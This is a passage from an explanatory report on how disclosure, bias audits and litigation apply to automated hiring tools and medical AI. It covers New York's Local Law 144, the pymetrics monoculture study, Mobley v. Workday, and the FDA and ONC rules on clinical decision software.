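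Eightfold also tests the score against progress through hiring rather than performance in the job. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Eightfold employees, compared the score with general-purpose language models on about 10,000 pairings. Eightfold's model had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the best of the others. The test counted candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. The result is therefore good evidence that the score predicts recruiters' choices, but not that the recruiters chose well. Coston identified this weakness in tests that reuse the training target.

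### Why one explanation tells a candidate so little

Suppose a company trains a model on its past decisions about hiring analysts, and its recruiters have always preferred people from banks.

| Previous employer | Applicants | Hired | Share hired | Hires who did the job well | Share of hires who did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 200 | 40 | 20% | 28 | 70% |
| Hospital | 200 | 10 | 5% | 8 | 80% |

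A model that predicts hiring will rate a typical applicant from a bank four times as likely to succeed as one from a hospital, though the performance records do not support that preference. An applicant from a hospital might receive a letter that cites "limited experience at similar companies", and the letter would be accurate. She could reply that hospital experience is relevant, but she would have no evidence, because the letter does not include the hiring rates or the performance of the people hired.

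Even the employer should be careful with the last column, because ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. Selective labels are also a problem, since the recruiters may have hired only exceptional applicants from hospitals.

Explanations are also harder to use in hiring because applicants compete with each other, which is less common in credit. A lender can usually approve everyone who reaches the pass mark, whereas an employer with 20 interview slots takes the 20 highest scores. An applicant who scores 4 is rejected if 20 others score 4.5, but the same application might have earned her an interview in a month with fewer applicants. An explanation of her own score would be identical in both cases, and advice on how to improve it could be useless if stronger candidates apply next time. To understand her rejection, she would need to know how the others scored, and employers have good privacy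 reasons not to tell her.

Employers that use language models can produce fuller reasons, but as Karvonen and Marks found, these can leave out what changed the decision.

### Does disclosure make lawsuits and research possible?

The hiring cases only partly support the argument, made by supporters of disclosure, that it is really meant for lawyers, journalists and researchers, who can piece together what no single applicant could. The complaint against Eightfold relies mainly on the company's engineering blog, patent, privacy policy and marketing. It cites the page about New York's law once, for the scale of the score. Eightfold published its most revealing description to impress customers, and no disclosure rule seems to have required it.

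The best-known suit over automated hiring didn't depend on an explanation either. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination in 2023 after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its platform. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. Hiring-bias claims against the company can go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A simple notice that an employer uses Workday might still help, since applicants can't sue a vendor if they don't know the employer uses it.

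Data requests by Uber drivers provide much stronger support. In 2025 Reuben Binns and other researchers at Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange to analyse records of about 1.5 million trips, which 258 British drivers had obtained from Uber using their data rights. After Uber introduced variable pricing in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. The data show that Uber gained from the change, which a driver with only their own receipts could not have established, but they can't prove what the pricing software was designed to maximise.

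A right to raw data made that study possible, and the researchers combined the data into something very close to an outcome audit. California's new rules could allow the same in hiring, because applicants will be able to ask for the tool's output. Several hundred applicants to one employer could pool their scores and compare the results for men and women without the employer's help. Colorado's notices would be less useful for this, because the act requires employers to list the types and sources of data but not the score. Even a large pool of Californian scores would not show how well the people hired went on to do the job, which only the employer knows.

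## Did bias audits in hiring catch what they were meant to catch?

In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers who use such software must publish the results of a disparity test every year, so applicants can see disparities without pooling their own scores. Supporters hoped this would help job seekers avoid biased tools and push vendors to build fairer ones. But few employers have published results, and a large independent study of hiring software found racial gaps that the city's calculation method can hide.

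### What the New York audit computes

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules narrow this to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule a conclusion drawn from other evidence. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives equal weight to the score and an interview. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers could use identical software and only one might need an audit.

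An independent auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the overall median. The median may be the wrong cutoff, because an employer may select far fewer than half the applicants. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 30/70, or 0.43.

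The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). No audit result counts as failing, so an employer could report an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though a rejected applicant might cite the number in a lawsuit under a different law.

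The audit leaves out age and disability. It also doesn't examine what the tool learned to predict, or whether the applicants the tool recommends do good work. A program that recommended applicants at random would get excellent audit results, because with enough applicants every impact ratio would be close to 1.

### Few audits, nearly all of them favourable

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

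The other 373 employers, for which no audit was found, did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, some may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition, and others may have put the audit somewhere hard to find. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't count the employers that broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculated that ignoring the law could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a federal discrimination case could cost much more.

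*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, later collected 116 audits from 44 published reports. The audits suffered from missing demographic data, pooled records from several employers, and test data used in place of data on real applicants. Test data can show how a tool treats the people in the test, who may be quite different from those who apply for a particular job.

Missing data can turn a failing ratio into a passing one. For example, a tool might pass 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. If only half of each group state their race, and the tool passed 300 of those white applicants and 250 of those Black applicants, the auditor calculates rates of 60% and 50% and reports a ratio of 0.83. This could happen if the employer asks about race late in the process, when many rejected applicants have stopped answering.

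### What state auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". City staff had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

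Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. All 32 companies were on lists of employers that had published audits, so the count leaves out employers that published none.

The department waits for complaints, but few reach it. When state auditors called the city's hotline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of the calls never got to the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received two complaints in two years, according to a company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. An applicant can hardly complain about a missing audit without knowing that the employer uses hiring software. The department likewise had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed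 nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it gets so few complaints, to look for violations by means other than complaints, or to investigate fully the violations the auditors found. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but with only two complaints to rely on, it would have little evidence either way. There seems to be no public account of how far it carried out its promises in 2026.

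Stricter enforcement would produce more audits with fewer mistakes in them. It would not change what the audits calculate.

### Four million applications to one vendor's models

Most employers that use such software buy it from a vendor, and many share the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one of them, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

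Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. A model built for the employer turns the results into a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends everyone who scores above 0.5. On average across the models, 41.8% of applicants get no recommendation. The researchers treat this as a rejection, because each position attracts about 2,400 applications and recruiters are unlikely to look at people the model doesn't recommend.

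They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. For the second condition they used a standard test for two proportions:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as significant, because a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance only about 5% of the time.

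| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The pooled figures pass the four-fifths rule for every group. Earlier research by pymetrics staff also pooled the data and found no cause for concern. But when the positions are examined separately, 82 of the 772 show adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 14.7% of that group's applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the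 most favoured group at those positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. As in this example, an overall gap can disappear even if the tool never favours Black applicants for any job.

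| | White applicants | Recommended | Black applicants | Recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 400 | 300 (75%) | 600 | 450 (75%) | 1.00 |
| Finance jobs | 600 | 300 (50%) | 400 | 120 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 570 (57%) | 0.95 |

The finance gap is far too large to be chance, with a *z* of about 6.3. It nearly vanishes in the pooled figures because Black applicants applied more often for warehouse jobs, for which the tool recommends most people. Pooling can also create a gap that exists in no single job, if one group applies mostly for the jobs that are hardest to get.

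US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. New York City's rules let a vendor give an auditor records from many employers, and Bommasani and colleagues interpret the city's worked example as pooling all those records. An audit that pooled records this way would have found no problem with pymetrics. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all the gaps; the exceptions were those for Black and Asian applicants to architecture and engineering jobs.

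When hundreds of positions are tested separately, some will show a gap by chance. Before any adjustment, 136 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The researchers then applied a correction that required stronger evidence, so that on average no more than about 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. After the correction, 82 positions remained.

Missing data are a more serious weakness. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers could not test positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated it. They expect they missed some affected positions and applicants, though the percentages could be too high or too low if the people who answered differed from those who did not. Many applicants lived outside the United States, so US law would not cover every position in the study.

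The data don't establish the claim in Stanford HAI's summary that these tools increase racial bias, because the researchers didn't know how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants. Recruiters might have done worse, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and found that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Very few positions showed adverse impact against women (1.75%) or men (0.1%). Racial gaps still appeared in use, perhaps because applicants for particular jobs differed from the people on whom the company had tested its models.

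### Rejected by every employer

Sharing a vendor can also hurt applicants regardless of their group. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If four employers each rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, only about 3% of people would be rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and still found that people were rejected from every position more often than chance would predict. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all of them.

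The researchers ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment by Kline and others, who sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as it would be if each company had decided independently. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of job and applicants' success rates, so a shared vendor may not explain all of the difference in total rejection.

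Reusing game results and models across employers probably explains some of the repeated rejections. People can take the pymetrics games only once every 330 days, so employers they apply to within that period use the same results. Forty-two models served more than one company, and anyone who failed one of these models at one company would automatically fail it at the others.

Applying to more jobs lowers an applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere, but slowly. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which yielded results for 939 people. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. In a simulation where people applied to jobs related to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models had made independent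 decisions.

A mistaken preference does more harm when many employers share it, because an applicant can't escape it by applying elsewhere. New York's impact ratios would not detect this, since they compare groups and don't track individuals across employers.

### Trained to recognise current staff

For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job from those of random people in its database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees to use.

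This is a proxy label. Even if an employer supplies only its best staff, the comparison group is random people, not employees who did the job badly. The invented percentages below show the share of each group that has a trait.

| Trait shown in the games | Good employees | Poor employees | Random people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious play | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Quick learning | 60% | 30% | 60% |

A model that compares the first column with the third will reward caution and ignore quick learning. An employer that wants good work should do the opposite, because good and poor employees are equally likely to be cautious, but good employees are twice as likely to learn quickly.

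The label might still be useful, because employees have at least got the job and stayed in it, and some random people would do it badly. But Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of job performance, so they couldn't tell whether the models chose good candidates or whether the people rejected everywhere would have done well. New York's law doesn't require anyone to check either of these things.

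### The older duty to validate a hiring test

Job performance has mattered in US employment law for more than fifty years. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that either requirement was related to doing the work. Employees who got those jobs before the requirements existed were performing well without meeting them.

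In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court examined a paper mill's evidence for its employment test. The mill had asked supervisors to compare pairs of employees and choose the better one, then checked whether their choices agreed with the test scores. The Court objected that nobody could know what the supervisors had been judging. It also objected that the study covered mostly experienced white workers, while the applicants who took the test were younger, often inexperienced and in many cases not white. In effect, the Court found fault with the label, which was the supervisors' choices, and with the training population.

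Under the guidelines that the EEOC and other agencies adopted in 1978, employers can validate a test in three ways. They can show that it samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist, that it measures a trait the job demands, or that its scores correlate with important results on the job, such as output, errors or absences. The third method is the most relevant to a model trained on current staff.

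For pymetrics, checking the model on the employees it learned from would be circular. A better study would score new applicants, hide the scores from recruiters and managers, and measure how well the people hired performed. It would provide little evidence about applicants whom recruiters rejected, and it would need a fairly large sample. With 50 employees, the correlation between scores and performance has to be above roughly 0.28 to be statistically significant, and a useful test could easily have a lower correlation.

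Of the hiring-tool requirements described so far, this one comes closest to testing the objective. But it normally applies only after somebody shows adverse impact. Pooling is therefore more harmful, because it can hide the evidence that would force an employer to validate its model. In a US workplace, each of the 82 positions could have prompted someone to ask whether the model predicts good work. Neither a pooled ratio of 0.90 nor a useless model that selects every group at the same rate would prompt that question.

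Even if the 1978 guidelines were withdrawn, Title VII would still require an employer whose practice has a disparate impact to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Congress added that requirement in 1991, and courts would have to apply it unless they accepted the Justice Department's new argument that liability for unequal effects alone is unconstitutional.

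### An age limit and a federal retreat

The EEOC's first settlement over hiring software concerned a much simpler fault. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered the pattern by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only as the younger person. In 2023 the company, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay a total of $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants and to stop rejecting people because of age.

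Comparing the results of only two applications exposed the rule. But the rule was explicit and absolute, so anyone who read the code would have found it. The case therefore shows little about whether outcome tests can expose a bad training target. A New York audit does not compare results by age, so it would have missed the rule unless the rule also produced a gap by sex or race.

The EEOC is now much less likely to bring a case based on unequal results, known as disparate impact. It removed its guidance on AI and hiring in January 2025. After Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to abandon disparate-impact enforcement, the EEOC decided to close all pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. Applicants can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and pay for the case themselves.

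### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday is the main test of whether private plaintiffs can do this. The EEOC supported the suit in 2024, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, even though it doesn't hire anyone for them.

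In May 2025 the judge let people over 40 join the age claim as a group. Workday objected that its tools might work differently at each employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the judge thought it enough at that stage that the plaintiffs had alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined.

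In June 2026, Lin held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly ran the system from its California headquarters. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. In July she refused Workday an early appeal of her ruling that federal law allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims over age.

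The plaintiffs also accuse Workday of using a bad training target. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports their allegation that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces to identify desirable applicants, which could reproduce earlier bias. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess applicants only on job qualifications. If the case reaches trial, the plaintiffs may be able to make Workday disclose more about the target than any disclosure law has.

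The plaintiffs suing Workday have not obtained the most useful evidence, the company's own bias-testing data. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups, but on 1 June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data, according to Law360's case timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A company can therefore carry out an outcome audit, tell customers about it and withhold the results from people suing the company. Privilege does help explain why a company would test at all, since it might look less hard for problems if it had to give every finding to its opponents.

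In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments, which show how hard it is to audit a tool from outside. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. The data it handed over did not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert also offered no opinion on what caused the rejections.

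Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used. A fairer comparison would include all applicants and test whether older people did worse, relative to younger ones, at the 112 employers than at the others. Even then, employers that turned the feature on might differ from the rest in other ways.

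A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. After nearly four years, no court has decided whether Workday's tools put any group at a disadvantage.

### California gives weight to testing

The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated employment decisions, which took effect on 1 October 2025, give employers a reason to test for bias and to show the results. They are separate from the state's privacy rules that start in 2027. The employment rules don't require an audit, but when an applicant sues for discrimination, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. A lack of testing may count against the employer. Employers must also keep data from automated decisions for four years, so later plaintiffs may have records that Mobley's lawyers lacked.

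Under these rules, a bad result matters and so does ignoring it, whereas an employer in New York meets its obligation once it posts the numbers. An employer that wants credit for its testing would probably have to give up privilege over it, because courts generally don't let a company rely on evidence it refuses to show the other side. The rules took effect after most of the rejections in Mobley's case, and no published decision seems to have applied them.

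They still focus on bias between groups. As under federal law, someone has to show a disparity before the employer must prove that its tool is job-related.

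## What must medical AI explain, and has the duty mattered?

In US medicine, an explanation can exempt a product from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that helps to diagnose and treat disease. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets certain conditions, including that clinicians can review the basis of its advice for themselves. A separate federal rule, in effect from January 2025 until 28 December 2026, requires vendors of medical record software to disclose what their predictive tools produce and how they tested them.

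### The exemption for reviewable software

Software must meet all four criteria to qualify for the exemption. It must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal, such as those from laboratory tests, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the last criterion, which requires the vendor to intend that the professional can "independently review the basis" of each recommendation and not rely primarily on it.

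Congress in effect treated the clinician as the safeguard. A doctor can check a recommendation against what she knows about the patient, as she would with a textbook. But the criterion concerns what the vendor intends, so nobody has to test whether doctors review the basis for a recommendation or catch mistakes when they do. In the JAMA trial, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

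The FDA interpreted the criteria strictly in its 2022 guidance. It asked vendors to describe in plain language how the algorithm worked, what data it relied on and what clinical studies had found about its performance. "The basis" of a recommendation therefore included some evidence about the whole model. The FDA also treated software as a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or a risk score for a particular disease, or if it supported urgent decisions. It worried that clinicians in a hurry would simply follow the software.

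Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, said that some of these conditions had no basis in the statute, Covington reports. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. It will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment where only one option is clinically appropriate, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation remains, because it is in the statute.

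Whether software counts as a medical device affects what its vendor must show the FDA. One of the agency's examples of exempt software displays current treatment guidelines for a diagnosis such as high blood pressure. A doctor can read the guideline and decide whether it suits the patient, and the vendor doesn't have to show the FDA that the product improves treatment. Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, however, is a device. It combines up to 22 measurements into a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Prenosis had to give the FDA evidence that the score predicts sepsis, and the agency authorised it in April 2024.

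For exempt software, an explanation replaces FDA review of performance. That review takes time and money, so vendors have a reason to design products that qualify for the exemption. This can be good for patients if it leads a vendor to replace an obscure model with rules that doctors can check. But a vendor might also keep its model, add a list of reasons, and present the output as one option among several. The model would still have the same training label and the same errors, and if the vendor had read the criteria correctly, the FDA would never examine either.

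### What vendors had to disclose

The disclosure rule, HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies medical record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021. ONC's guide to the rule, *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists 31 "source attributes" that vendors must describe in plain language for each predictive tool they supply. A vendor may mark 11 of them as unavailable.

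| What the vendor describes | May it say the information is unavailable? |
|---|---|
| Who developed the tool and who paid for it | No |
| The value the tool produces, and whether it is a prediction, a recommendation or something else | No |
| Intended use, patients and users, and known risks | No |
| Who was included in the training data, and how relevant they are to the intended setting | No |
| Accuracy and fairness on data from the same source as the training data | No |
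| Who tested the tool on outside data, where and how | Yes |
| Accuracy and fairness on outside data | Yes |
| Accuracy and fairness on the hospital's own data | Yes |
| Studies of whether patients did better | Yes |

A vendor is allowed to leave out most of the information a hospital would need to validate a model's performance. It could comply by reporting only how well the model predicted the label it was trained on, which doesn't help the hospital if that label is wrong.

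The entries on output and purpose are more promising. Suppose a tool's output is listed as "expected medical spending over the next 12 months" and its purpose as helping hospitals find patients who need extra care. A member of a hospital's buying committee could object that spending is different from need, without using statistics and before the tool had scored any patients. An explanation of one patient's score would be much less likely to prompt that objection, because models of spending and of need rely on much the same facts. The disclosure also applies to every patient the tool scores, so a correction would not depend on each of them complaining.

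However, the rule requires disclosure of the value a tool produces, which isn't necessarily the label its developer trained it on. A vendor could truthfully write "a score from 0 to 100 for care management" without mentioning spending. A requirement to name the recorded outcome in the training data would have prevented this omission. The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring this, but only in documents for regulators.

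The rule has other limits. Vendors only have to show the descriptions to a limited set of users whom the hospital chooses, so patients have no right to see them. A record vendor doesn't have to describe another company's tool that it doesn't supply, even if the tool's results appear on the vendor's screens. Each vendor decides for itself whether a product counts as a predictive tool.

### Did anyone read the disclosures?

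In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the source attributes, less than a year after they became compulsory. It said it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever looked at them, and had seen no evidence that the disclosures had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test an algorithm on its own patients. When ONC adopted the rule, it had estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now concluded it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable.

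The evidence behind this admission is thin. Hospitals did not have to report whether they read the disclosures, and a committee that rejected a tool after reading one would have had little reason to announce it. ONC relied partly on reports from record vendors, who considered the requirements burdensome and objected that other companies selling similar AI did not face them. Still, supporters of the rule don't seem to have documented a case in which a disclosure changed a hospital's decision.

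Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the repeal, reports that a large majority of public comments on removing the disclosures opposed it. Some commenters argued that ONC was considering the wrong readers. Few clinicians will study a model's training data during a night shift, but the people who buy software and monitor its safety have time to do so, and they can refuse to buy a model or have it switched off. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

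ONC finalized its HTI-5 rule in October 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes the source attributes and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, which also drops many requirements unrelated to AI. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, said it was still evaluating the rule but welcomed several changes.

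ONC argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But as Nonalgorithmic points out, many of the tools inside record software are outside the FDA's device review, which leaves only the discrimination rule to cover them. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital could do this conscientiously and still use a model whose badly chosen target harms patients of every group.

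Hospitals can write the 31 items into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, or test the tools themselves. Many were not testing before the disclosures began. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that, in a 2023 survey, 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. Some hospitals have probably started testing since. Large hospitals with data scientists can do without the vendor's disclosures more easily than small ones.

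### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

No regulator seems to have published an action against a vendor over a missing or false source attribute. The nearest case is one Texas brought under its general deceptive trade practices law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold generative AI software that summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals were using it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced a settlement, alleging that such figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

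A hospital could hardly have checked the claim on its own. If it reviews *n* summaries and finds no severe errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, it would have to review about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. The reported rate also depends on what counts as severe. A company that counted only errors likely to kill a patient could report a tiny rate for a product that often got drug doses wrong.

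The settlement addressed this second problem. If Pieces advertises an error rate, it must explain what the rate means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the product is for, and its known limitations. These duties resemble the source attributes, but they apply to one company for five years. The announcement didn't state the true error rate or require Pieces to lower it, so the case mainly corrected what hospitals were told about the product.

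### Does medicine need explanations at all?

The philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have often used treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium is still uncertain. They accepted these drugs because patients did better on them. Plausible theories have also led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that regulators should demand careful evidence that an AI system is accurate at a specific task and limit its use to that task, without also demanding that anyone can explain it.

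In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar conclusion from the weakness of existing tools. A heat map marks a place on the image, so the doctor has to guess what the model responded to there, and people tend to assume it was what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore think that explanations can't justify a decision about an individual patient, and they would put thorough validation first. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors study a model's general behaviour.

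The pneumonia model is a problem for anyone who relies on validation alone, because it predicted the recorded deaths well and would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. London's stricter standard would have required evidence for the real task, deciding whom to send home, but a trial of that decision could have killed patients with asthma. Physicians who saw the readable rule found the fault without putting anyone at risk. The case supports explanations of the kind Ghassemi and colleagues accept, which cover a whole model and go to people looking for faults, much more than it supports heat maps at the bedside.

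Defenders of explanations also argue that they help doctors decide when to trust a tool. A study can show that a tool is right for 90% of patients, but a doctor wants to know whether her patient is one of the other 10%. If the explanation lists a potassium level that she knows is a laboratory error, she has a good reason to ignore the advice. This is probably the strongest argument for explaining single outputs, and it fits the UK credit experiment, where people were very good at spotting false data. But they were worse at spotting bad rules, so a doctor who checks the inputs may come to trust a model that has the wrong target.

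Explainability also matters for consent. Julia Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that omitting it threatens core ethical values in medicine, including patients' ability to make informed choices. Rosalind McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments, and objects that a ranking designed to maximise lifespan builds in a value the patient may not share. A patient who would accept a shorter life with less suffering needs to know what the ranking maximises and whether a different goal would change it, which she could not learn from a list of the test results that put chemotherapy first.

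The argument from liability is that doctors need to be able to give reasons for decisions they may have to defend in court. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen wrote in JAMA in 2019 that US law gives doctors an incentive to follow the usual standard of care even if an AI system recommends something else. A doctor who departs from that standard on the system's advice, and harms the patient, may have to defend that choice. An explanation could help establish whether she missed an obvious mistake, but it would not show that following the advice was reasonable. Evidence that the system had been right about similar patients would be more useful for that.

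Outside tests can supply that kind of evidence or show that it is lacking. Researchers found, for example, that Epic's widely used sepsis model performed much worse than the company had reported. But neither London's standard nor that of Ghassemi and colleagues will protect patients if a hospital judges a model that predicts spending by how well it predicts spending.

### Reasons for refusing to pay

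Explanations may help most when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment. US health insurers generally have to give a specific reason for a refusal and explain how to appeal. The patient's doctor can then respond with medical records, and can often show, for example, that the patient still can't walk. It is harder for a rejected borrower to prove that she would have repaid a loan.

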